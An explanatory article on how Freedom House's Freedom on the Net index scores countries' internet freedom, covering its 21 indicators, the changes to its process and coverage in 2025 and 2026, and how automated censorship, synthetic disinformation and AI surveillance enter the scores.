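# How Freedom House's Freedom on the Net scores countries, and how it captures AI

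## How does Freedom on the Net turn a country's internet into a score out of 100?

Freedom House publishes Freedom on the Net, an annual index of internet freedom around the world. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) describes Freedom House as a nonprofit founded in 1941 that works to advance democracy and human rights. The index gives each country a score from 0 to 100, with 100 the most free, and the score determines whether the country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

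Freedom House piloted the index in *Freedom on the Net* (2009), which covered 15 countries. Annual editions began with *Freedom on the Net 2011* (Kelly and Cook, 2011), which covered 37. Coverage grew to 65 countries by 2019 and 72 by 2025, before Freedom House cut it to 38 in 2026.

Scores from the first decade need care because the scale ran the other way, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Freedom House reversed it in the 2019 edition to match Freedom in the World, its flagship report on political rights and civil liberties, published since 1973 (Freedom House, *Acknowledgements*, 2019). Estonia's 10 in the pilot, the best score that year, is equivalent to 90 on the current scale.

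### What the index rates

The score describes the situation of a country's internet users rather than grading its government, a distinction Freedom House drew in the pilot. Under the current rules, set out in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, the ratings still concern the rights that individuals enjoy in practice, and states, technology companies and other nonstate actors can all affect those rights.

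A liberal constitution therefore earns few points where the courts do not enforce it, and harm counts against a country no matter who causes it. *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) cites several kinds of harm to explain conditions in Germany, which lost points that year. These include prosecutions of people who made memes about politicians, intimidation of journalists by far-right actors, which led to more self-censorship, and cyberattacks on a political party by hackers with ties to the Russian state. A country can also lose points when nobody has done wrong, such as when unreliable electricity or a natural disaster cuts people off.

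Freedom House judges countries against international human rights law, in particular Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to hold opinions and to seek, receive and share information. Freedom House accepts that states may sometimes restrict these rights. A restriction must be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, meaning it goes no further than the aim requires. Censorship and surveillance should also be transparent and minimal, and the people they affect should be able to appeal.

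So a country does not lose points merely for having rules about online content. But blocking gambling or pornography sites, even with a good aim, can count against it if a more effective remedy was available or if the block also takes down material that human rights law protects. In the United States, the recent TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) counts the law among the government's positive efforts, but also reports that civil society groups object that its procedure for removing content lacks safeguards against false reports. Proportionality is a matter of judgment, so two people who agree on all the facts about such a law could reasonably score it differently.

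### The 21 indicators

Freedom House scores internet freedom using 21 questions, called indicators, in three categories. Category A, Obstacles to Access, covers whether people can get online. Category B, Limits on Content, covers what they can find and publish there. Category C, Violations of User Rights, covers the consequences they may face from the law, the police, companies and hackers.

The table lists each indicator's subject and maximum points. The last column shows how the points add up, using the scores from Freedom House's *China*, a country report in the 2025 edition.

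| Indicator | Subject | Maximum | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Infrastructure, speed and quality of connections | 6 | 5 |
| A2 | Cost, and gaps in access between regions and groups | 3 | 1 |
| A3 | Government control of infrastructure to restrict connectivity | 6 | 1 |
| A4 | Obstacles to a diversity of service providers | 6 | 0 |
| A5 | Independence of regulators | 4 | 0 |
| A | Obstacles to Access, total | 25 | 7 |
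| B1 | Blocking and filtering by the state | 6 | 0 |
| B2 | Pressure on publishers and platforms to delete content | 4 | 0 |
| B3 | Transparency, proportionality and appeals in restrictions | 4 | 0 |
| B4 | Self-censorship | 4 | 0 |
| B5 | Manipulation of online information by powerful actors | 4 | 0 |
| B6 | Economic and regulatory constraints on publishing | 3 | 0 |
| B7 | Diversity and reliability of information | 4 | 1 |
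| B8 | Ability to form communities, mobilise and campaign | 6 | 1 |
| B | Limits on Content, total | 35 | 2 |
| C1 | Legal protection of expression, and independent courts | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Laws that penalise online activities | 4 | 0 |
| C3 | Penalties that people actually suffer | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | Restrictions on anonymity and encryption | 4 | 0 |
| C5 | State surveillance | 6 | 0 |
| C6 | Monitoring and data collection by companies | 6 | 0 |
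| C7 | Extralegal intimidation and violence | 5 | 0 |
| C8 | Hacking and other cyberattacks | 3 | 0 |
| C | Violations of User Rights, total | 40 | 0 |

A higher score always means more freedom, even when the indicator is named after a problem. For example, six points on B1 would mean that a country has little or no improper blocking.

The indicators come with nearly 100 subquestions, which guide the scorer but carry no points of their own. A3 has five. They cover whether the government slows or shuts down connections during events such as protests and elections, whether it centralises infrastructure in a way that would make this easier, whether it blocks major platforms, whether it blocks particular functions such as internet calls, and whether marginalised communities are affected most. The scorer considers the answers together, following Freedom House's coding guidelines (its rules for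 turning events, laws and practices into points), and gives A3 a single score from 0 to 6. The checklist doesn't set how many points to deduct for a "yes" to any one subquestion, and Freedom House notes that some subquestions will not be relevant to every country.

Freedom House's *Methodology & Checklist of Questions* (2013) divided questions A4 and C6 each into three parts worth two points apiece, covering internet service providers, cybercafes and similar businesses, and mobile phone companies. The current checklist does not divide them. Because subquestions carry no points, Freedom House can add new ones, as it has for AI, without changing any question's maximum score.

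The maximum scores for individual indicators have changed at least once. The pilot had 19 indicators, with the same 25, 35 and 40 points for the three categories. For the 2011 edition, Freedom House split the censorship indicator, then worth 8 points, into one on blocking (6) and one on deletion (4). The two extra points match a cut in the same category, where the maximum for manipulation of online content fell from 6 to 4. Vesteinsson and Baker later found that manipulation, now B5, had shown the most consistent global decline of all 21 indicators over 15 years.

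### China's nine points

A country's total score is the sum of its indicator scores. In category A, China's five indicators score 5, 1, 1, 0 and 0, for 7 points out of 25. In category B, it gets one point each for B7 and B8 and none for the other six indicators, for 2 out of 35. In category C, it gets 0 out of 40. Its total is therefore 9 out of 100, below the 40 points needed for Partly Free, so its status is Not Free.

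The country report links events to indicators by letter and number. Under A3, it records that in August 2024 the authorities cut the journalist Gao Yu's home and mobile connections to punish her for her online commentary. Under B1, it reports the discovery of a separate blocking system in Henan Province, in addition to the national one. Under C3, it lists prison sentences of 3 to 12 years for six activists who had organised an opposition party, largely online. Under B8, it describes how protests online and offline in July 2024 led the central government to weaken a policy that would have hurt investors. The report does not explain each point separately, but events like these protests may help explain why B8 scored 1 rather than 0.

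More than half of China's total comes from A1, the indicator on infrastructure. These five points reflect how well the network runs, while other indicators cover what the state does to the people on it. In the pilot, Cuba scored 90 on the old scale, which would be 10 today, almost the same as China in 2025. But Cuba had the worst possible result on access, so all ten of its points came from the other two categories, where China has two points. The comparison is rough because the pilot's indicators were somewhat different, but it is a reason to check the category totals before treating two countries with similar scores as similar.

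### What the weights imply

Each indicator is worth between 3 and 6 points. Nine are worth 6, for a total of 54 of the 100 points. If a country with a score of 100 went from perfect freedom to total repression on one of those nine, and nothing else changed, its score would drop to 94.

A serious measure tends to affect several indicators at once. Blocking a social media platform is relevant to A3 as a restriction on connectivity, to B1 as censorship, and to B8 if the purpose is to stop people organising. In principle, as many as 18 points are at stake, but actual changes are much smaller. The largest decline in 2026 was Iran's, which fell four points, from 13 to 9, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026), a report from the Persian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. That year, the authorities imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days in January and then, from February, cut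 off most of the population for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown the index has recorded. The decline was small partly because Iran had few points left to lose.

Because the score is a sum, gains in one area can also offset losses in another. Vesteinsson and Baker report that scores for Morocco, the Philippines and Uzbekistan improved in 2025 because internet service had spread and become more affordable. They add that these countries' governments have records of digital repression and still lack safeguards for free expression and privacy. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that these governments had become more tolerant.

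A zero on any one indicator doesn't prevent a country from being rated Free. On paper, a country could score zero on A3, B1, C3, C5 and C6, keep full points on everything else, and finish with 70, which counts as Free. The case is artificial, since people whose government shuts down networks, blocks websites, jails bloggers and spies on everyone will censor themselves and stop organising, which would lower the country's scores on B4 and B8 too. Such a result is unlikely because abuses tend to occur together, but nothing in the formula rules it out.

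### Status and the coverage period

A score of 70 to 100 makes a country Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and 0 to 39 Not Free. Freedom on the Net reversed its scale in 2019, but these bands correspond exactly to the old ones (0 to 30, 31 to 60 and 61 to 100), so the reversal did not in itself change any country's status.

The United States scored 73 in 2026, four points above the top of the Partly Free range. It had lost three points in the previous edition, and losing four more would make it Partly Free. Vesteinsson notes that the score did not change in 2026 even though the restrictions behind the earlier drop had persisted. For instance, federal authorities carried out extensive surveillance of online activists in Minnesota, and police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme. The score measures how free people are during the year rather than counting the year's abuses, so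 a bad situation that stays equally bad produces the same score again.

The labels are much coarser than the scores. A country at 69 is Partly Free and one at 70 is Free, even though their conditions are nearly identical, and the Partly Free label also covers a country at 40. Iran stayed Not Free when its score fell from 13 to 9. Label changes attract attention, as when Georgia went from Free to Partly Free in 2026 and Nicaragua went from Partly Free to Not Free in 2025.

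Each score also applies to a specific coverage period, which now runs from June to the following May. The 2026 edition, published on 22 October 2026, assesses June 2025 to May 2026. Earlier editions used different periods, with the pilot covering the calendar years 2007 and 2008 and the 2011 edition covering 2009 and 2010.

The cut-off can be awkward to apply. China has a national digital identity system through which people verify who they are to use online services. The authorities issued the measures governing it in May 2025, but these took force in July, after the coverage period for the 2025 edition had ended. Freedom House still discussed the system under C4 and C6 in that edition, because major platforms had already put it into use after a draft came out in July 2024. Turkey's parliament passed a bill to keep children under 15 off social media in April 2026, but the bill did not yet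 have full approval when the next coverage period closed at the end of May.

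## Who sets the scores, and what changed in 2025 and 2026?

Until 2024, an outside researcher who knew the country usually made the first decision about its scores, such as whether self-censorship there deserved a 1 or a 2. Since 2025, Freedom House's own staff have made that decision. Both arrangements are expert coding, in which informed people assign scores by judgment under common rules, but far fewer people now do the scoring.

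### Country researchers and review meetings

In the older process described in Freedom House's methodology, staff invited at least one researcher or organisation to cover each country and trained them to apply the 21 indicators. The researchers wrote a full narrative report and submitted it with draft scores. They then attended a regional ratings review meeting, where participants challenged one another's draft scores and adjusted them under the coding guidelines. Afterwards, staff edited every report and reviewed all the scores a final time to make sure they were comparable across countries.

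A local researcher is likely to know whether the police enforce a law, but may have little to compare the country with. Someone used to heavy censorship might score moderate censorship too generously. Participants in the regional meeting could catch this by comparing the score with those of neighbouring countries. If a whole region's scores were too harsh or too generous, that comparison would not reveal it, so the check fell to the staff, who saw all 72 countries.

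Freedom House says more than 95 researchers took part in the 2024 edition. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom covered the Netherlands, and Edina Harbinja of Aston University covered the United Kingdom. Freedom House sometimes chose experts who lived abroad to cover repressive countries. Ted Henken, who wrote the Cuba report, worked at Baruch College in New York.

Freedom House withheld the names of its researchers for 25 of the 72 countries in 2024, including China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia, because they asked to remain anonymous. It grants anonymity to protect people's safety. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) reports that people in at least 57 of the 72 countries, a record number, faced arrest or imprisonment for what they had expressed online. It also reports that police in Georgia raided two researchers from the Atlantic Council, a US think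 tank, who had studied online influence operations there. The 2024 edition named its Georgia author, but the 2025 edition did not name the Georgian experts whom Freedom House consulted.

Anonymity is an imperfect sign of repression, since the researchers for Taiwan and Ghana also asked for it. It also prevents readers from checking a researcher's qualifications or political ties, so they have to trust that Freedom House did.

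### Staff take over the scoring

Freedom House reversed the order of work for the 2025 edition. Its own staff researched all 72 countries and reviewed each country's scores, then asked independent experts to assess the scores for a majority of the countries. After the scoring, staff summarized the main developments in each country, and experts commented on the summaries for a smaller group of countries. Freedom House mentions no regional meetings in its account of that year.

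Part of the old network stayed on in a reduced role. Of the 19 named people and organisations that Freedom House thanks as independent experts for 2025, 11 had written a country report the year before, including Gürkan Özturan on Turkey and Olga Kyryliuk on Ukraine. Anonymous experts from four more countries also took part. A majority of the 72 countries is at least 37, so some of these experts probably checked more than one. A regional body such as the Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network, which had covered only Indonesia in 2024, would be well placed to do so.

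The staff also shrank. Freedom House credited ten staff contributors in 2024 and six in 2025. Five of the 2024 contributors appeared in a list of former employees in 2025.

It is hard to say whether this made the scores better or worse. A small team may well apply the guidelines more consistently than 95 researchers around the world. But it cannot follow every country's courts and local-language media as closely as specialists can. If the team misunderstands a guideline, it may also repeat the mistake in every country, and nobody else could have noticed where no outside expert checked the score.

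The 2024 narrative reports described each country's situation at length, with footnotes, but the 2025 and 2026 reports are abridged. They list fewer events under each indicator, so readers have less evidence for working out why a country got its score or arguing that it should have got a different one.

Hendrix and Jahangir report a similar arrangement for 2026, in which staff wrote the country summaries and consulted independent experts on only a subset of the countries. That may mean less outside checking than in 2025, when experts assessed the scores of a majority, although a subset of 38 could still be a majority. The main essay had three authors in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026.

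### The loss of US government money

These changes happened because Freedom House lost funding. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that froze US foreign aid. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025) quotes Freedom House's announcement that the freeze ultimately ended more than 80 percent of its programmes and activities. Freedom House laid off a large part of its staff.

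Freedom on the Net had depended on a multiyear grant from the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. The government terminated the grant on 4 March 2025, almost three months before the coverage period ended. Vesteinsson told Iyer and Hendrix that Freedom House then had to end its longstanding contracts with researchers and redesign the project. The project continued with money from other public and private sources.

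Most of those sources had contributed before. In 2024, the funders were the State Department, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, Google, the Internet Society (a nonprofit that promotes an open internet), the New York Community Trust and the telecommunications company Verizon. In 2025, the State Department and Verizon were no longer funders, and the Internet Society Foundation and Proton, which sells encrypted email and a virtual private network (VPN), had joined. Hendrix and Jahangir report that the Dutch ministry, Google and the Internet Society were among the funders again in 2026.

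Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018) already listed Google as a funder, alongside the State Department. Since then, the largest government involved has left, so the remaining donors may matter more. How much more is unclear, because the acknowledgements name donors without giving amounts.

### Can donors influence the scores?

Freedom House says it is committed to editorial independence and that its donors "have no influence over the content of our publications." It also says US-based private donations pay for all its US-related research and activities. Freedom House says it used no government money for the 2026 edition of Freedom in the World, though Google and Meta were among that edition's donors. Freedom on the Net still receives money from the Dutch government, and the Netherlands was one of the countries it scored in 2024.

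The index rates countries, so Google has no score of its own, but several indicators concern businesses like Google's. C6 covers how companies collect and monitor their users' data, so lax practices by large platforms can lower a country's score. B2 covers pressure on platforms to delete content, including laws that make them excessively liable for what their users post. Both a civil liberties group and Google could object to such laws, the group on principle and Google because of the expense. If a technology company did have influence, it would be more likely to affect the policy recommendations, or which practices the subquestions treat as harmful, than one country's total.

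Proton's position is similar. It sells technology that gets around censorship, including a VPN. Blocking VPNs counts against a country under B1, and Vesteinsson calls for more investment in anti-censorship technology. The general manager of Proton's VPN business spoke on the panel at the launch of the 2026 report.

None of this is evidence that a donor has changed a score. The loss of State Department funding also removed an older conflict of interest, in which the US government paid for an index that scored both the United States and its rivals. The timing could raise a different suspicion, because the United States lost three points in the same edition in which Freedom House lost the grant. Freedom House bases the drop on events that readers can check, such as the detention of foreign nationals for one to two months over nonviolent online expression.

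Under the old process, an outside researcher proposed scores and a group of colleagues discussed them, so quite a few people would have noticed if a score later changed without a good reason. Now that staff set the scores, fewer outsiders can notice such a change, and readers have to trust Freedom House more.

### From 72 countries to 38

In November 2025, Vesteinsson told Iyer and Hendrix that Freedom House was still assessing how it could deliver the research each year. The next edition was about half the size, with 38 countries kept and coverage of 34 paused. Vesteinsson says Freedom House chose the 38 to represent a range of regions, regime types and kinds of internet control. The word "paused" suggests that the others could return, and the report includes a request for donations.

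Hendrix (2026), in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, published Vesteinsson's estimate that the 38 remaining countries have about 71 percent of the world's internet users, compared with 89 percent for the 72 countries covered in 2025. Freedom House dropped 47 percent of its countries but only about 18 percentage points of its coverage of internet users, because the countries it kept are much larger on average. With over 5.5 billion internet users worldwide, those 18 points represent roughly a billion people.

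The cut makes the headline figures easy to misread. The table's 2025 figures come from Freedom House's press release *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies* (2025), and its 2026 figures come from Vesteinsson. The numbers of unchanged countries and the percentages of countries are calculated from these figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries assessed | 72 | 38 |
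| Share of the world's internet users | 89% | about 71% |
| Countries that declined | 27 (37.5%) | 16 (42.1%) |
| Countries that improved | 17 (23.6%) | 8 (21.1%) |
| Countries with no overall change | 28 (38.9%) | 14 (36.8%) |

The published totals don't show whether declines became more common between 2025 and 2026. The share of countries that declined rose from 37.5 to 42.1 percent, but the two figures cover different groups of countries. A direct comparison requires knowing how many of the 38 countries in the 2026 figure declined in 2025. If 18 of the 27 declines in 2025 were among these countries, the group's share fell from 47 to 42 percent. If only 12 were, it rose from 32 to 42 percent.

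The difference is also small. At the 2025 rate of 37.5 percent, about 14 of the 38 countries would have declined in 2026, so the apparent acceleration amounts to two countries. The 2025 rate is itself slightly uncertain, because Vesteinsson and Baker give 28 declines in the web version of that year's report, while the PDF and the press release give 27. Freedom House also did not choose the 38 countries at random. It chose them partly to show different types of internet control, so the group may contain a larger share of governments that are tightening those controls than the full 72 did.

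Rankings have the same problem. Iceland was the freest country in 2025, with 94 points, followed by Estonia with 91. In 2026 Estonia came first, again with 91, according to the VPNLab.io editorial team's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026). Iceland would have had to lose at least three points to fall level with Estonia, so the most likely explanation is that it is one of the 34 paused countries.

Hendrix and Jahangir put the share of the world's internet users who live in countries rated Free at 9.1 percent in 2026. If Freedom House stops assessing a Free country, its users no longer count towards that share, even though their internet is as free as before.

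### What a reader can still compare

Readers can still reasonably compare a country's scores between two editions that both include it, because the scale, the 21 indicators and the coding guidelines stayed in place when the staff took over. Staff scored both of the editions that show Iran's four-point fall in 2026, for instance, and the fall doesn't depend on which other countries the index covered.

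Comparing 2024 scores with 2025 scores requires more care, because different kinds of scorers set them. Kenya lost six points in 2025, the largest fall that year, after the authorities shut down the internet for about seven hours, the first such restriction reported in the country, and arrested hundreds of protesters. Given those events, a change of scorers is unlikely to explain a drop that large. But a one-point change can come from a single indicator moving one step, which may reflect only a difference of judgment. If the country report describes no new event or law that would explain the change, it is safer not to read anything into it.

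Comparing two countries within the same edition avoids the change of process, although outside experts may have checked one score and not the other. For a paused country, the 2025 score is the latest available and describes conditions only up to May 2025, so using it for a later period would miss any changes since then.

Researchers can also compare averages and counts of declines across the two years, but only for countries that appear in both. Freedom House offers the data on request, so a researcher could look up how the 38 countries did in 2025 and determine whether their decline has sped up.

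## Where do automated censorship, AI surveillance and synthetic disinformation enter the score?

Freedom on the Net has no indicator for AI. AI counts only through the subquestions, when it affects a right that the index already measures, such as privacy or access to information. Two governments that remove the same critical posts, one with machine-learning software and the other with human censors, could well get the same score. The software makes a difference to the score if it lets the government remove more posts or leaves people with nobody to appeal to.

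Three uses of AI matter most for the score. Automated censorship is the use of software, including machine-learning systems, to block, filter or remove content. Synthetic disinformation is false or misleading AI-generated text, images, audio or video spread to influence opinion. AI surveillance is state monitoring that uses AI to collect, sort or interpret data about people. The table shows where each fits in the 2025 checklist.

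| Practice | Indicator | Relevant wording in 2025 | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated censorship | B1 | Advanced technology that automates censorship or increases its scope | By 2020 |
| | B2 | Forced deletion of content, with no mention of automation | Before 2014 |
| | B3 | Laws requiring generative AI systems, among others, to restrict content | Legal duties by 2023, generative AI in 2025 |
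| Synthetic disinformation | B5 | Automated systems that generate or amplify narratives | Amplification by 2020, generation in 2025 |
| | B7 | False or misleading content that undermines access to reliable information | 2021 |
| AI surveillance | C5 | AI used for online surveillance without appropriate oversight | AI by 2020, limited to "online" in 2021 |
| | C6 | Legal rights over personal data, including biometric information | Personal data in 2021, biometrics by 2023 |

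Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013 Methodology & Checklist of Questions*, which covers May 2013 to April 2014, has nothing on AI or automation under B1, B3, B5 or C5. The closest it comes is deep-packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as it passes through a network. Under B5, the concern was people employed by governments to post favourable remarks in chat rooms. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020 Methodology Questions* (2020) includes automation under B1 and B5, and AI under C5.

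Generative AI took longer to appear in the scoring questions. The Taipei Times (2023) reported Freedom House's warning that easy access to the technology was making disinformation faster, cheaper and more effective. Yet Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023 Methodology Questions* (2023) mentions AI only once, in a C5 subquestion that already existed in 2020. Freedom House added generative AI to B3, and the generation of content to B5, two years later. Until then, scorers could still count AI-generated propaganda under B5 and B7, which covered false information however it was produced.

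### Automated censorship

One subquestion under B1, which covers blocking and filtering, is whether the state buys, or makes service providers buy, "advanced technology to automate censorship or increase its scope." The wording has not changed since 2020. Because the subquestion is about buying technology, a scorer can consider a purchase before anyone has shown how well the system works.

"Advanced technology" is also much broader than AI. Freedom House's *India*, the full country report in the 2024 edition, cites a 2018 finding by the research group Citizen Lab that India was using filtering technology from the Canadian company Netsweeper. The report also describes how Indian service providers block websites, for instance by tampering with the system that translates a site's name into its numerical address. Software does this filtering and blocking automatically, but neither requires machine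 learning. India scored 3 out of 6 on B1, and that score doesn't distinguish simple blocklists from more sophisticated systems.

The subquestions under B2, on forced deletion, don't mention automation, but one covers platforms' liability for their users' posts. Heavy penalties give a platform reason to set its filters to remove anything doubtful, including lawful posts. The scorer can count the loss of those lawful posts under B2 without knowing whether a person or a program removed them.

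B3 covers the transparency and proportionality of restrictions. Its 2023 checklist included laws and binding legal decisions that require platforms, internet service providers and other intermediaries to restrict content. In 2025, Freedom House added generative AI systems to those covered. The new wording would include, for example, a law requiring chatbots to refuse questions about a banned opposition party.

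Chatbots did not fit the older subquestions well. B1 is mostly about blocking material that exists elsewhere, and B2 is about deleting it, but an answer that a chatbot never gives leaves nothing to block or delete. The 2025 addition still covers only legal requirements. If a company trains its model to avoid a subject because officials hinted that it should, the nearest match is a B2 subquestion on informal pressure, but that subquestion concerns the removal of content by publishers, platforms and hosts. Vesteinsson raises a broader concern that AI models can reinforce censorship by governments such as Russia's and China's, but does not link it to an indicator.

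Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2024 Methodology Questions* (2024) lacks B3's subquestion on legal duties, and much of its other wording is closer to the 2021 checklist than to the 2023 one. Freedom House may have dropped the subquestion for a year and then restored it, or it may have published an older draft under the 2024 label. Either way, generative AI appears in neither the 2023 nor the 2024 version, so Freedom House added it in 2025.

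### One set of rules, several indicators

India's 2021 internet rules require platforms with at least five million users to deploy automated tools that find and remove certain kinds of content, particularly child sexual abuse imagery. Freedom House's country report places this requirement under B3, even though B1 is the indicator in the checklist that mentions automated censorship. The B3 discussion also covers a 36-hour deadline for removing unlawful content after a platform receives notice.

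That choice makes sense because the rules legally require platforms to remove material from their own services, whereas B1 mainly concerns blocking by the state and internet service providers. India scored 2 out of 4 on B3. The B3 section also covers secret blocking orders, government committees that hear appeals against platforms' decisions, and court orders that block whole websites, so readers can't tell how much the automated tools contributed to the lost points.

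Other parts of the same rules come up under at least five more indicators:

- B2 includes the state's emergency powers to block content without a hearing.
- B4 includes civil society groups' concern that the rules will lead digital media to censor themselves.
- B6 includes a requirement for online news publishers to give the government details about themselves and monthly reports on complaints.
- C4 includes a requirement to trace the original sender of a message, which WhatsApp challenged in court.
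- C6, on companies' handling of user data, appears among the report's cross-references for the rules.

Most of these problems would remain if India repealed only the duty to use automated tools, so they can't all be attributed to automated censorship. Adding up every indicator that a law affects would therefore exaggerate AI's role in that law.

A single tool can also raise more than one kind of concern. In 2022, the Indian news site The Wire withdrew its reporting on Tek Fog, an alleged app for automating political propaganda and harassment. Freedom House (2022) then added an editor's note to its India report, saying it had cited the stories under both B5 (manipulation) and C7 (intimidation). Neither indicator's score had changed that year, so Freedom House had no points to correct.

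### Synthetic disinformation

In 2020, one subquestion under B5, on manipulation by powerful actors, was about whether officials and others secretly used people or automated systems to "artificially amplify" political narratives or smear campaigns. That wording covers fake accounts that repost an article thousands of times, but it doesn't clearly cover a language model that writes the article. The 2024 checklist still referred only to amplification, and the 2025 version changed this to "generate or artificially amplify."

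The change probably clarified the rules more than it extended them. In 2020, another B5 subquestion already covered false or misleading information that foreign or local actors coordinated for political purposes, if it had a significant impact on public debate. A fake video from a government campaign could have counted under that subquestion. The new wording makes it easier to count covert production of synthetic material even when its effect on public debate is hard to establish.

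B5 covers manipulation by governments and other powerful actors, so it wouldn't count an AI-generated video of a politician that a teenager posts as a joke, even if it spreads widely. The video may still count under B7, which depends more on how content affects people's access to information than on who made it. Until 2020, B7 concerned only the diversity of online information. In 2021, Freedom House added reliability, with subquestions on whether misinformation undermines access to credible sources and whether false content contributes to offline harms such as violence. In 2025, it replaced "misinformation" with "false or misleading content."

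A campaign can fall under both B5 and B7. The Wire's *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Year in a Row* quotes Freedom House's account of one that followed a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025. Government-linked influencers and commenters in India and Pakistan posted waves of inflammatory AI-generated content, which drowned out reliable news. The government links point to B5, and the loss of reliable news to B7.

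However, this is an interpretation of the checklist, because the India report for that year does not list the posts among its coded events. The abridged 2025 edition of Freedom House's *India* gives the country 1 out of 4 on B5 and 3 out of 4 on B7, the same as the year before, so a reader could not tell from the scores alone that the campaign had taken place.

India's B5 score had fallen from 2 to 1 in the 2024 edition, and Freedom House did not mention AI in its explanation. It cited false claims by parties, candidates and officials during the 2024 elections, and the government's use of state resources to manipulate information. Much of the evidence describes work done by people. According to a *Washington Post* investigation that the report cites, the ruling party and its allies had a network of 150,000 workers in the state of Karnataka who spread political messages on WhatsApp.

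The report also describes a doctored video of a government minister, Amit Shah, which accounts affiliated with opposition parties shared in April 2024. It does not attribute the video to AI. The video appears under B5, and the arrests of social media workers connected with the accounts belong under C3, which covers penalties for online activity. So the same video can count twice, as manipulation and through the state's response to it.

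Freedom House lists misleading AI-generated content as a common method of manipulation, alongside paid commenters, imitation news sites and influencers who promote governments without disclosing their ties. B5 covers all of these methods with a single score out of four. A fall in that score is therefore weak evidence that a government has started using AI, unless the country report describes a campaign that used it.

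### AI surveillance and street cameras

In 2020, one C5 subquestion concerned whether state actors used AI and other advanced technology for "surveillance without appropriate oversight." Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021 Methodology Questions* (2021) changed "surveillance" to "online surveillance," and that wording has remained since. The edit made the subquestion consistent with C5 itself, which already concerned state surveillance of internet activities.

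The current wording clearly covers a security agency that uses AI, without appropriate oversight, to search social media for government critics. But there may be little reason to deduct a point for investigators' use of AI if a law defines its purpose narrowly and an independent body reviews the searches.

Facial recognition in the street is harder to place. The 2020 subquestion, read on its own, would have covered police who use cameras to identify passers-by, since this is AI surveillance. Since 2021, the subquestion has covered only online surveillance. Through 2024, C5 also included a subquestion on whether local police "surveil residents". Its example was the stingray, or IMSI catcher, which imitates a mobile phone tower to identify nearby phones, but its wording was not limited to the internet, so it was the most natural remaining place for street cameras. Freedom House dropped that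 subquestion in 2025.

Facial recognition could still affect the score when it is connected to people's online activity. If police compare camera footage with photographs collected from social media, this could fall under C5, which also has a subquestion on monitoring publicly available posts. If police use facial recognition to find and arrest someone over a post, the arrest counts under C3. B8 covers surveillance that restricts people's freedom to organise online. But if a city installs cameras that recognise everyone who walks past, and the police never link the results to online activity, scorers have little basis in the checklist for deducting points.

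This limit is reasonable for an index of internet freedom, but it means that C5 doesn't measure AI surveillance in general. Two countries could have the same C5 score even if one had facial recognition throughout its cities and the other had none.

Scorers may not apply the limit strictly, since the subquestions are only guidance. Under C5, the 2024 India report discusses Aadhaar, a national biometric database that the government uses to provide services such as food aid and scholarships, which are not internet activities in any ordinary sense. The same section covers spyware, interception systems and police searches of phones and laptops, but not facial recognition. India scored 1 out of 6 on C5.

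C6, by contrast, has broadened. In 2020, it concerned whether companies had to help the government monitor their users' communications. In 2021, Freedom House widened it to cover companies' own data collection and people's legal rights over that data. The 2023 checklist specified that personal data included biometric information, and it also covered government purchases of data. A company that builds a database of faces and sells access to the police could therefore lower a country's C6 score, even where the same police force's cameras would fall outside C5.

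### When laws against AI harms lower a score

Laws that address AI's harms can improve internet freedom. C7 counts sharing intimate images without consent as harassment, so a law that reduces such sharing could improve a country's score. In February 2026, the United Kingdom amended its law against creating or commissioning these images to cover AI tools. Vesteinsson supports such efforts.

Some protective laws create problems under other indicators. Australia's online safety regulator announced in September 2025 that the country's age checks for under-16s would apply to certain AI companies, particularly those with chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Vesteinsson notes early research suggesting that these chatbots could harm minors psychologically. But age checks can involve face scans or photographs of identity documents, which raise concerns about anonymity (C4) and data collection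 (C6). A breach at a contractor for the social platform Discord may have exposed 70,000 identity photographs that users had submitted to challenge age estimates.

Laws can do more direct damage when they are vague or when officials abuse them. Vesteinsson describes one such case in India and another in Mexico but doesn't give their indicator codes. The codes assigned below are therefore interpretations based on the 2025 checklist, and assume Freedom House kept the same wording for 2026.

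In February 2026, the Indian government passed rules requiring technology companies to ensure that AI-generated content carries prominent labels. Vesteinsson calls labelling a positive step, and it could help on B7 if it makes fakes easier to recognise. But the rules also cut the deadline for platforms to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three.

Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026) describes the deadline as applying to synthetic content deemed unlawful, whereas Vesteinsson says it applies to any content the authorities flag. By Vesteinsson's account, a law about AI has also made it easier for the government to remove ordinary journalism and satire.

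The three-hour deadline fits B2 because it increases the pressure on platforms to delete content, and B3 because it leaves little time to judge whether a request is lawful and proportionate. Platforms may respond by automating more decisions or by removing whatever the government flags. India had 1 point on B2 and 2 on B3 in the 2025 edition, so even zeros on both would lower its total by only three points.

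The Mexican case began when San Luis Potosí, a state in central Mexico, changed its penal code to ban both the unauthorised use of AI to imitate a person's image or voice and the intentional spread of AI-generated disinformation. The law has an exception for journalism, but Vesteinsson reports that in May 2026 the authorities used it to arrest and detain two online journalists, apparently over their coverage of a video in which a local gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor responded that the video was made with AI.

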